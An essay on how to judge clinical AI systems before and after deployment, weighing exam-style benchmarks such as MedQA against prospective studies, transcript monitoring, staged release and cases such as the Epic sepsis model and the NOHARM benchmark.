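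Microsoft has perhaps the best test result in the field, at 83%, but it has not treated that score as permission to release MAI-DxO for patient care. It wants evidence from real patients, so it plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In this study, which is close to a shadow deployment, patients will receive standard care, and those who consent will also talk to MAI-DxO so that researchers can compare its advice with the doctors' decisions.

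### Whether an exam tells as much about a model

A licensing exam works for doctors partly because human abilities tend to occur together, so examiners can test a few and reasonably assume much of the rest. Someone who can explain why an ACE inhibitor causes a cough has usually also spent years on hospital wards, notices when a patient is three weeks old and knows when to call for help. A model may learn what is in a textbook without acquiring the habits that doctors pick up alongside it.

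Some evidence suggests that a model can be good at one clinical skill and worse at a closely related one. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested leading models across five areas of clinical reasoning. The models were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but did worse at differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, according to HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026). Doctors normally reach a final diagnosis by working through a differential, so a high score on final diagnoses is good evidence that a doctor has both skills but weaker evidence that a model does. Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026), a repost of a Medscape article, includes a researcher's term for the general pattern, a "fragile frontier", where a model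 excels on one test and fails another.

Supporters of licensing can answer that human skills are only loosely correlated too. Some people pass every exam and make poor doctors, which is one reason residency exists. If a model's skills are separate, examiners can test them separately, much as the FDA's ten elements would. Supervised practice also draws on whatever skills real cases need, including those no one thought to write a question about.

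This answer defends the supervised period better than it defends the exam, but it does not settle how far a supervisor can generalise. A senior doctor who watches a resident handle fifty difficult patients can safely assume that the resident will manage the easy ones, but a model has to be checked on the easy ones too. Supervisors also learned which mistakes to expect by training people, so they may trust a model's fluent, well-organised answer more than they should.

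### What monitoring can detect

Suppose a hospital group releases a chatbot that handles 10,000 conversations a month, and that one in 2,000 contains an error that harms the patient. About five patients a month are affected. Clinicians review a random 10% of the conversations, or 1,000 a month. (Utah plans a similar share for the last phase of its pilot.)

If one in 2,000 conversations contains a harmful error, the chance that 1,000 reviewed conversations contain none is (1,999/2,000)^1,000, or about 61%. In most months, the reviewers would see no harmful errors and might conclude that the chatbot was safe.

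| Share reviewed | Conversations reviewed | Harmful errors expected among them | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |

If reviewers read 10% of transcripts, it takes six months to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful error. By then, about 30 patients have been harmed. This assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful error they read. If they recognise seven in ten, it takes more than eight months, and about 43 patients are harmed. Many harmful errors are hard to recognise from a transcript. For example, advice to stay at home can look sensible until the patient turns up at another hospital.

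Monitoring works much better for common problems. If one conversation in 100 contained the error, the reviewers would expect to read ten of them in the first month and would almost certainly notice. A hospital can also choose which conversations to review. Suppose half the harm falls in the 10% of conversations that mention chest pain or a young baby. If the reviewers spend all their time on those, they would expect to see 2.5 harmful errors a month, and the chance of seeing none drops from 61% to 8%. This helps only with dangers that somebody foresaw, so a review aimed at babies and chest pain would miss a chatbot that mishandled a blood thinner.

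Trials can miss rare errors just as benchmark tests can, which is a good argument for monitoring after release. If a chatbot makes a harmful error about once in 2,000 cases, a 500-case test would contain no such error 78% of the time, and a trial with 2,000 patients would contain none about 37% of the time. For a harm this rare, only actual use supplies enough cases. Few companies or hospitals could run a study large enough to rule it out before release.

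But monitoring cannot fully replace evidence gathered before release. Reviewers find an error only after a patient has been exposed to it. Without a comparison group, they can count the chatbot's mistakes but cannot tell whether it helps patients, so nobody would know whether withholding it leads to more deaths.

### When the model changes

A company can replace its model overnight, whereas a doctor changes little in the month after passing an exam. A hospital that accesses the model over the internet may not be told about the replacement. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and has already followed it with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, so a licence lasting a year or two could outlast several models.

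Newer versions can be worse at some tasks. In the MAI-DxO study, GPT-5 alone solved 78.9% of the very hard cases, while the later GPT-5.5 alone solved 72%. With Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors, the order reversed: GPT-5 solved about 83% and GPT-5.5 almost 87%. The same update could therefore have harmed one product and improved another. Bergman similarly writes that the White House's plan for voluntary review of frontier models before release would assess the underlying models, although "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer".

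The obvious remedy is to rerun the test after each update, as the FDA suggests, and a computer can do most of this in a day. But the overall pass rate is a poor guide. Suppose the old version missed 25 of 500 questions and the new version also misses 25, but 15 of them are questions the old version got right. Both versions score 95%, and patients whose cases resemble those 15 are worse off. A hospital should check which questions changed from right to wrong and how serious each new error is. It also needs unpublished questions, to limit contamination.

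Updating the model weakens monitoring, and rerunning the test does not fix this. A new version may make different mistakes, so months of reassuring reviews of the old version are much weaker evidence about the new one. In the example above, if the model changes every three months, there is a 22% chance that reviewers see none of a given version's harmful errors before it is replaced.

Reviewers would also be slow to notice if an update made the chatbot more dangerous. Suppose the rate of harmful errors doubles to one in 1,000, and the hospital investigates whenever reviewers find two or more in a month. Ten patients would be harmed in the first month after the update, but the chance of an investigation that month would be only about 26%. Even at the old rate, the same rule would trigger an investigation in about 9% of months. Requiring more errors before investigating would reduce false alarms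 but miss more real increases in the error rate.

A hospital can avoid some of this by insisting on a fixed version of the model and moving to the next only after testing it. But the hospital then keeps the old version's known faults for longer, and developers do not support old versions forever.

### Larger samples, narrower licences and staged release

Supporters have three practical answers to these weaknesses, and each gives up some of the speed that made the position attractive.

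Reviewers can read more cases, but they must read about 6,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error that occurs once in 2,000. At five minutes each, that takes 500 hours of clinicians' time. A large hospital group can spare those hours, but the rural centre in Bergman's example would struggle to, because it is using AI to make up for a shortage of clinicians. A supervised period with 250 patients, as in the first phase of Utah's pilot, would have an 88% chance of showing no such error.

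Regulators can also license the model for a narrower range of uses. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would create three classes of licence and four levels of autonomy, and would guarantee a decision within 90 days of a complete application. A narrow licence reduces the variety of cases, so a sample of a given size covers more of them. It can also keep the model away from decisions where one mistake is fatal. But the model has to detect when a case falls outside its licence. Bergman expects the AI to hand such cases to a human, and examiners would have to test this skill separately, on patients who do not say that their problem is unusual.

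The most persuasive answer is staged release, because it reduces harm without extra reviewing. In the same example, the clinicians can read 1,000 chatbot conversations a month. If the hospital group releases the chatbot to everyone at once, the clinicians need six months to read 6,000 conversations, and about 30 patients are harmed in that time. If the group instead limits the chatbot to 1,000 conversations a month, the clinicians can read all 6,000 in the same six months. The chatbot makes about three harmful errors, and reviewers could stop some of them if they read the advice before the patient does. However, 54,000 conversations do not take place. Whether that loss is too great depends on what those patients would have done instead, so a rural area without doctors might reasonably choose a faster schedule than a city with many clinics.

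Staged release works only if the hospital decides in advance what would make it stop. One harmful error in 6,000 conversations is compatible with a true rate of either one in 2,000 or one in 20,000, and a hospital that has already paid for the system will be tempted to assume the lower rate. Bressman told Penn LDI that states that license AI should set clear standards themselves "rather than letting model developers set the terms". Bergman thinks every health system should also test a product on its own patients, because a vendor's good results may not carry over to another hospital. As a warning, Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting a life-threatening reaction to infection.

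A staged release can also provide the control group that monitoring lacks. If a hospital group randomly chooses which clinics get the chatbot first, researchers can compare their patients' outcomes with those at the clinics still waiting. The hospital group learns whether the chatbot helps while it is already in use, which answers much of the complaint that models are replaced before their trials finish. The hospital group would have to keep the same version throughout each stage and be prepared to withdraw a model that had passed its exam.

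## The case for using benchmarks only to choose candidates

Even a staged release usually begins with a passed test. Zhang, Jeong and four colleagues, including Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Nigam Shah of Stanford, argue against this practice in *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They think developers should use benchmarks to improve methods and pick promising models, but should justify deployment with other evidence, such as prospective studies. Their reason is that many past models that topped benchmarks did badly in practice at clinical tasks that looked closely related, while some systems with modest scores helped patients.

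However, if a system with a modest score can help patients, a hospital that shortlists by score may discard a useful one. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, thinks benchmarks can screen out really bad approaches but cannot identify good ones. Screening out bad approaches calls for a low pass mark. A hospital that shortlists only the three highest scorers on MedQA is using the benchmark to identify good models, which Reiter thinks benchmarks cannot do.

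### "Do not measure" or "cannot establish"

The paper circulates under two titles. On the conference's site, the full title of *Position* is "Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI", and the researchers write that benchmarks "often tell us very little" about readiness. Ghassemi's research group, Healthy ML, uses that title too. Another listing gives the title as "Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI", and in the abstract there, the researchers write that benchmarks "fundamentally cannot" establish readiness.

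The weaker claim concerns existing benchmarks, and someone could refute it by building a new one whose scores predict clinical results. If the stronger claim is right, better benchmarks can improve the shortlist but can never justify releasing a model.

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) gives a way to check whether a test result settles a given deployment decision. It does if the same decision is right for every system that would produce that result. If some of those systems should be deployed and others should not, the decision remains open no matter how high the score is. Formally, if E(s) is the test result for a system s and D(s) is the right decision about it, the test is sufficient when E(s) = E(t) always implies D(s) = D(t).

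Tests that covered every possible input to a dose calculator would meet this condition for the claim that its arithmetic is right, but tests of a chatbot that advises parents would not. Suppose two clinics use the same chatbot, and only one has a nurse who phones every parent it sends to hospital. The model's score is the same in both clinics, but more babies may reach a doctor in the one with the nurse. Adding questions to the benchmark could not reveal this difference, because the benchmark tests only the model. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman and colleagues (2026) make the general point that no benchmark, however well designed, can settle whether a proxy outcome resembles the real one. "Cannot" therefore seems right for claims about what happens to patients, but too strong for narrow claims about what a program outputs.

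A system with a lower score can also do more good if staff have time to act on its alerts. Suppose 100 patients develop a serious infection. One system flags 80 of them, but busy nurses act on only one alert in five, so 16 patients get earlier treatment. A second system flags only 50, but a nurse with time set aside acts on four alerts in five, so 40 patients get earlier treatment. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) examines this problem using records of 85,160 patient encounters at eight New York hospitals. Hospitals often set the alert threshold using only the model's predictions, which is not the best choice when staff can answer a limited number of alerts.

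### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of a good score that did not carry over is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Bergman also cites as a warning. It is not a language model. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released it in 2018 as a logistic regression, a formula that calculates a risk score from weighted facts in a patient's record. Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

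Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that, at the alert threshold they examined, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays, so 1,000 stays would include about 70 cases. The model would flag 23 of them, miss 47 and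 raise false alarms about roughly 170 other patients.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients.

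The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a good score could partly reflect what the doctors had worked out. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) reports that the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, once researchers counted only the predictions made before treatment planning began, when doctors could still have learned something new from a warning.

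This is good evidence against trusting a developer's own score, but weaker evidence that prospective studies are necessary. The Michigan researchers found the problem in past records. A retrospective test at an independent hospital, with a clinical definition of sepsis, could have exposed it before release.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, from 2022, uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it across 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports the range for the first version across several outside studies.

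| Version | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC found by outside researchers |
|---|---|---|
| First (2018) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.47–0.83 |
| Second (2022) | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 |

Epic's figures held up this time, but a hospital could learn little from them about what using the model would be like. At thresholds that catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. Those thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or get too many alerts. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether fewer patients died, which a hospital most needs to know and cannot learn from an AUROC.

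IBM publicised agreement as high as 96% for lung cancer between Watson for Oncology, its system for recommending cancer treatments, and a panel of specialists. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* reports that a later Korean study found 48.9% agreement for colon cancer, and about 20% among patients aged 70 and older. The 96% and 48.9% figures are only loosely comparable because they concern different cancers, but the result for older patients shows that an overall figure can hide much lower agreement within a subgroup.

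### What an exam question gives away

The MedQA-style question about the man with a cough includes his new blood pressure tablet, normal X-ray and raised potassium. A real patient might say only that he has been coughing for three weeks. Whoever wrote the question has already found the relevant facts and left out the rest, which is much of a doctor's work.

In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (July 2026), Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues use this difference to argue against autonomous triage, in which a model decides on its own how urgently a patient needs care. They accept that models have the medical knowledge, and their objection does not cover tools that assist clinicians. They worry that a patient will leave out the decisive fact and the model will not ask for it.

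In one example, a 41-year-old woman tells a triage chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She does not mention that it peaked within seconds, that it was the worst of her life or that it began as she lifted a suitcase. Those details suggest a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill. The chatbot does not ask about them. It lists tension headache and migraine, mentions a haemorrhage only when prompted, and assigns her to routine follow-up.

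Sivanathan and colleagues support this with a study of 1,000 simulated headache consultations. Models given a complete history diagnosed patients with 97.5% accuracy. When the researchers cut the history to 20%, the share of cases that models identified as too early to decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and their lists of possible diagnoses did not get longer. A careful doctor would consider more dangers when given less information. Models that did well on written scenarios also did much worse in a trial where members of the public described the problem themselves.

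They trace the fault to training. A model learns to continue text in the most probable way and to give answers people like, and neither goal reflects that missing a haemorrhage is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. This may explain the results, but it does not show that the fault is permanent. They also cite a randomised study of 13,917 people in which AI agents that carried out a structured interview before committing to a diagnosis did better than agents that let the user lead. But in other work, simply telling a model to ask more questions lowered diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%.

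If developers can give a model the skill of asking the right question, testers can measure that skill by deliberately withholding facts. Sivanathan and colleagues propose such tests, but would treat a pass as "a screening hurdle" until scores on simulated patients predict results for real ones. Their position is very close to Zhang's, except that they specify what would change their minds.

Their argument also exposes a weakness in the demand for prospective studies. In one prospective study, Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE took histories from 100 urgent-care patients, but clinic staff had first excluded anyone who needed emergency care. In another study, an autonomous system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 encounters that had cleared a threshold for the system's confidence, and in 87.0% of encounters below it. If researchers enrol only straightforward cases,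 a study on live patients can therefore miss the woman with the headache, just as an exam can.

### New doctors and ordinary software

Zhang's rule resembles what already happens to medical graduates, so requiring a randomised trial of a model may be less unfair than it looks, even though newly qualified doctors don't face one. Graduates take a licensing exam, and residency then provides evidence about each of them that no exam could. Alaa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that the US exam checks whether graduates have the basic knowledge to begin, and is a proxy for readiness in the way that the SAT is for success at college. Deborah Raji, who studies AI evaluation at Berkeley, goes further in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, saying that multiple-choice questions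 do not indicate actual performance even for real doctors.

On this reading, Zhang and Bergman disagree less than they seem to. Both would require a model to pass a test and then perform well with patients under supervision. But Bergman's scheme could allow a regulator to shorten the supervised stage because of a high test score, which Zhang's rule forbids.

The rule is stricter than current practice for ordinary clinical software. The FDA cleared UpDoc's insulin app without a clinical performance study, and Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without first checking them on their own patients. Epic's first model suggests that this practice is too lax for software that influences urgent treatment. But it would be wasteful to require a prospective study of a program that calculates kidney function from a published formula, since anyone can check the output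 by hand.

### Drafting and other low-risk work

Reiter observes that hospitals find AI easier to deploy for administrative tasks, such as writing up notes, than for clinical ones. *RESPClinBench* (2026), a benchmark for lung medicine, makes the related point that a system that drafts follow-up instructions needs different validation from one that recommends a change of inhaler. If "prospective study" always meant a large trial with deaths as the outcome, Zhang's rule would block many useful drafting tools for little gain in safety.

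A lighter version of the rule still makes sense for drafting, because a benchmark cannot show how well doctors check the drafts. Suppose a model inserts a false allergy into one discharge summary in 200. If doctors catch nine in ten of these errors, one summary in 2,000 goes out with a false allergy. If they skim and catch only half, it is one in 400, even though the model and its benchmark score are the same. A hospital could measure the difference, with no risk to patients, by planting 100 known errors in practice drafts and counting how many its doctors remove. This would follow the advice in *RESPClinBench* to begin in simulated or silent workflows, and it would take days rather than years.

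### Who would run the studies, and who would pay

*CardioBench* (2026), a heart-care benchmark, recommends that prospective studies of higher-risk uses measure how well clinicians and the model perform together, how much time they save, how many errors they catch, whether clinicians trust the model too readily, and what happens to patients. Such studies are rare. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of studies of language models in medicine up to late 2025, in which only 19 of 4,609 studies were prospective randomised trials with real-world data.

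Cost is one likely reason why few chatbots are tested in trials. Suppose 2% of families who rely on ordinary phone advice reach hospital dangerously late, and a chatbot would halve this. A trial would need about 2,300 families in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If only 0.2% arrived late, it would need about 23,500 in each group. A hospital that ran such a trial would pay for all of it, while every other hospital could use the result for free. A developer has more money and more to gain, but also has a reason to choose easy patients and a weak comparison.

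Zhang and colleagues call for policy changes that would align incentives with clinically grounded evaluation. A regulator could do this by letting a benchmark pass qualify a system only for a silent trial, so that a company that wants a wider market has to produce clinical evidence. Bellibatlu (2026) designed a test of this kind in *RISED*. It gives a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive on each of five aspects of a system, and success qualifies the system only for a silent trial. One system with an AUROC of 0.961 failed on two aspects and was inconclusive on a third.

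Somebody independent would still need to design or check the companies' trials, and small developers might not be able to afford trials at all. Public funding would help with both problems, at taxpayers' expense. Raji suggests a cheaper first step, in which hospitals publish lists of the AI products they use and vendors disclose how they test them. Buyers could then at least ask which products have evidence from patients. They might need to ask, because more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's first model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

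## The case for better benchmarks, and how well scores track clinical performance

Zhang and colleagues would keep benchmarks out of release decisions. Other researchers think the current tests are at fault and that a better test could have a larger role. Such a test would need evidence of construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability its makers claim it measures, and predictive validity, the degree to which its scores predict performance in actual use. A hospital that releases models based on a pass mark depends mainly on predictive validity.

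### What psychologists ask of a test

Alaa and colleagues take both ideas from psychology. Psychologists can't measure depression directly, so they use questionnaires such as the Beck Depression Inventory and then check that they measure depression. They compare the questions with the official list of symptoms. A 1982 comparison found that the Beck inventory fully covered six of the nine diagnostic criteria of the time, partly covered two and left out agitation. Psychologists also compare the scores with psychiatrists' diagnoses and with what later happens to the patients. They check, too, that the scores agree with other measures of depression and do not simply reflect an unrelated trait.

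Researchers have done similar work on medical licensing exams, for instance by comparing doctors' USMLE scores with their later careers. All of that evidence concerns people. Yet Alaa and colleagues found that 60 of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models over five years tested models on public benchmarks made from medical exams, most often MedQA.

### MedQA against hospital records

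Alaa and colleagues then checked MedQA against the records of a large academic medical centre. They took questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis, and for each one found ten doctors' notes that named the same drug or diagnosis in the plan. For a question about a blood clot in the lung, for example, they would find ten patients with that condition. The models then had to reach the decision from the real case, without answer options.

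The first three columns of figures below are theirs. The last follows from the others by arithmetic.

| Model | MedQA questions right | Hospital cases right | Cases right where the model got the exam question right | Cases right where it got the exam question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
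| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Each question has ten matched cases, so a model's overall result on hospital cases is a weighted average of the last two columns. For PMY MedLlama, this average is 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.36.

Alaa and colleagues compare a model's success rate on hospital cases after a correct MedQA exam answer with its overall success rate. The first is only slightly higher, so they conclude that a correct answer does not strongly predict clinical performance. This comparison understates how well MedQA predicts performance, because the overall rate already includes the cases that follow a correct answer. A fairer comparison is with the cases where the model got the exam question wrong. By that measure, PMY MedLlama was about five times as likely to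 handle a case correctly if it had answered the exam question correctly, and Orpomed was more than three times as likely. The exam answer made much less difference for GPT-4 and Chimera Llama.

Even so, no model got more than 56% of the hospital cases right on topics where it had passed the exam question. MedQA scores also didn't show which of the seven models would do best on the hospital cases. Llama 3, for example, came sixth on the exam but first on the hospital cases. The rank correlation between exam scores and hospital results in this table is −0.04, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order and a value around 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

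Seven models are too few to settle the matter, and all of them are now old. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the hospital notes, which lowered its score. Alaa and colleagues concede that the matching was also crude, since two patients with the same diagnosis may have little else in common. But they found plausible reasons for the drop. Every model's MedQA score fell as they added answer options, so having few options was helping. MedQA also focuses more on diagnosis than treatment, and its cases mention far fewer medical concepts than real notes, which are full of details irrelevant to the decision.

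They propose testing benchmarks before using them to test models. Hospitals would run public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the validity scores, so no patient data would leave the hospital. Researchers would compete to write benchmarks that many hospitals validate, and a company could choose one validated in places like those where it hopes to sell. This would be much cheaper than a trial, but a comparison with past records would miss anything that depends on how staff use the model, such as whether nurses have time to act on its alerts.

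### Broader tests and stricter audits

Researchers at Stanford built MedHELM to cover more of a clinician's work than exams do. They drew up a taxonomy of 121 tasks, had 29 clinicians check it, and found or made at least one dataset for each subcategory. The data include patient notes, billing-style codes, and conversations between patients and clinicians. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* describes an early version with 31 datasets, 11 of them new. Gong, Bang and colleagues report that the collection later grew to 35 benchmarks, 18 of them new, in their review of 39 medical benchmarks, *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025).

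MedHELM is a real advance on MedQA because a hospital that wants a model to draft notes can look up the results on documentation and ignore the rest. But wide coverage is evidence only about what the benchmark contains. The hospital still can't infer from a model's score how often it would make mistakes on the hospital's own patients. Alaa and colleagues also point out that benchmarks built on real data, including MedHELM, still involve design choices that need validation.

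MedCheck provides 46 criteria for judging benchmarks rather than models. Gong and colleagues audited the 39 benchmarks they reviewed in a similar way, using a general tool for appraising research. The reviewers could not reach a verdict on ten of them (26%) because the developers had published too little about matters such as how they chose the questions. Only three of the exam-style benchmarks accepted "insufficient information" as an answer, although that is often the right response to someone who mentions only a headache.

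Free-text benchmarks have a further problem because other language models usually grade them. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an experiment in which several model judges scored the same material and barely agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was about 0.04, although each judge was consistent with itself. If every judge puts the models in the same order, the ranking does not depend on the choice of judge, but a model might still reach a pass mark of 80 with one judge and miss it with another.

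### Benchmark scores and results in published studies

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, made the widest attempt to measure predictive validity. They collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 studies, each of which had compared at least three models on a clinical task, and checked whether models with higher benchmark scores also did better in the studies. MedQA was the best predictor of the 15 benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.59 and a Kendall's tau of 0.52. Kendall's tau is based on pairs of models. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.52 means that the model with the higher MedQA score also did better on the clinical task in about three-quarters of pairs, compared with half by chance.

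That would make MedQA a reasonable aid to shortlisting, but much of what Kim and Yoon count as clinical performance is itself exam performance. Multiple-choice questions produced 66% of the results, and 39% came from board exams or quizzes. MedQA predicted results on board-exam questions well, but was considerably worse at predicting results on case vignettes and common patient questions. It also poorly predicted performance in patient communication, overall management and extracting information from clinical text. In Alaa's much smaller study, which used cases from actual notes, the correlation disappeared.

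GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, predicted clinical results almost as well as MedQA, with a rank correlation of 0.54. A good measure of medical ability should outperform a mathematics test by a wider margin. Both scores probably reflected general capability, since newer and larger models in that period were better at nearly everything.

The estimates are also rough. The average task compared only 3.6 models. With three models, swapping two adjacent ones in the ranking can lower the correlation from 1 to 0.5. About 42% of the medical benchmark scores were missing, so Kim and Yoon filled them in with a statistical model.

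Gong and colleagues compared models' scores rather than their rankings. Leading models scored 84–90% on exam-style benchmarks, 45–69% on benchmarks that imitate clinical practice and 40–50% on safety. Gong and colleagues conclude that exam scores are misleading proxies for clinical readiness and that autonomous deployment is not currently justifiable.

Their figures support this less strongly than they appear to, because different models took different tests. The bottom of the practice range, 46%, is o3-mini's score on DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult cases from medical journals on which practising physicians average 20%. The top, nearly 70%, is Claude 3.5's score on tasks in a simulated health record. The safety range comes from a single benchmark. Elsewhere, the review gives the six models' average on that benchmark as 54.7%, with a specialised medical model at 91.2%. Gong and colleagues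 have low certainty in comparisons across benchmarks.

A gap between two tests also doesn't show whether one predicts the other. If every model scored exactly 30 points lower on a test of clinical practice than on an exam, the exam would predict the practice score perfectly. Gong and colleagues cite a more informative result from other researchers, who found that diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 62.7% when models had to reach a diagnosis through conversation with the patient.

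### NOHARM

In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, last revised July 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues set out to measure potential harm directly. Their cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. They chose 100 of 16,399 consultations, ten in each of ten specialties, and changed details to protect the patients. They then made ten variants of each case by adding facts that should not affect the advice.

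Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases from 1 to 9. For a simple urinary infection, ordering a urine test would rate high and prescribing opioids would rate low. A model makes a severe error if it omits an action all three raters considered essential, or recommends one all three considered severely harmful. Another language model matches each answer to the list of actions, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Matching is a narrower task than scoring an answer out of 100, which may explain why the agreement was so much better than in the experiment *No-Harm-Jury* cites.

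Wu and colleagues report results for 20 language models and four products for clinicians that look up medical sources before answering:

| Source of the advice | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| System with the lowest rate | 2.9% |
| System with the highest rate | 24.6% |
| Doing nothing in every case | 37% |

The four clinical products had the lowest rates. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a test the patient needed. A system can therefore be dangerous without writing anything false, and a benchmark that only checks whether statements are correct would miss most of these errors.

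AMBOSS, a medical information company, advertises that its product had the 2.9% rate, the lowest of any system tested. But Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the four clinical products. The 1,100 tasks are variations on 100 cases, and a model that fails one version tends to fail the others. Given the researchers' estimate of this overlap, the set carries about as much information as 120 to 180 unrelated cases.

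The clinical products' lead also reverses the result of the Nature Medicine study, in which general models did better. The two studies tested different versions of the systems, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Still, a hospital that relied on MedQA could buy a different kind of system from one that relied on NOHARM.

NOHARM has a stronger claim to construct validity than MedQA because its cases come from real requests for advice and its scoring reflects what could happen to the patient. Its predictive validity is still unknown, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading its rates as rates of actual patient harm. The unanimity rule makes the count of severe errors conservative, but the grader may inflate it by marking an action as missing when the answer only implies it. The cases are also mostly puzzling outpatient ones, so the rates may not apply to hospital wards or routine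 visits.

A model's advice would also normally go through a doctor before reaching the patient. When Wu and colleagues randomly assigned 101 generalist physicians' cases to different kinds of help, access to GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' plans. But the physicians often left out the model's good suggestions, and they still scored below leading models working alone. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a doctor using a model would get the same NOHARM score as the model alone.

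#### Whether other benchmarks predict NOHARM results

According to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*, safety scores in the first version of the study correlated at 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and at 0.64 with LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Squaring these correlations shows that GPQA-Diamond accounts for 37% of the variation in safety scores and LMArena for 41%. No outside benchmark's scores tracked completeness, which is more worrying because many severe errors are omissions.

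The July 2026 version compares NOHARM with six outside benchmarks. Across all models, more capable models had lower rates of potential severe harm. When Wu and colleagues kept only the top half of models on each benchmark, the relationship almost vanished. Much of the overall correlation therefore comes from weak models that do badly on all the tests. Hospitals rarely consider those models, so the near-zero relationship among the top half is much more relevant to a buyer.

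### Why a high correlation can leave the best model unsafe

Suppose a hospital group tests five models on a benchmark, then counts the severe errors each one makes when advising patients who write in with symptoms and when drafting appointment letters.

| Model | Benchmark score | Severe errors per 10,000 patient messages | Severe errors per 10,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 2,400 | 24 |
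| B | 78 | 1,800 | 18 |
| C | 85 | 1,200 | 12 |
| D | 91 | 700 | 7 |
| E | 96 | 300 | 3 |

In both jobs, the correlation between score and error rate rounds to −1.00, meaning higher scores go with fewer errors. Dividing every error rate by 100 does not change the correlation. Model E has the highest score and the lowest error rate in both jobs, but it still makes a severe error in 3% of its replies to patients, or 300 severe errors a month if the group receives 10,000 messages.

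Model E would meet a pass mark of 95 for both jobs. If the group could tolerate at most ten severe errors per 10,000 uses, E would be acceptable for letters, but its error rate for patients' messages would be 30 times the limit. A strong correlation can justify using a benchmark to choose between models, but to set a pass mark, the group also needs to know the error rate at each score in the particular job, and how uncertain that estimate is.

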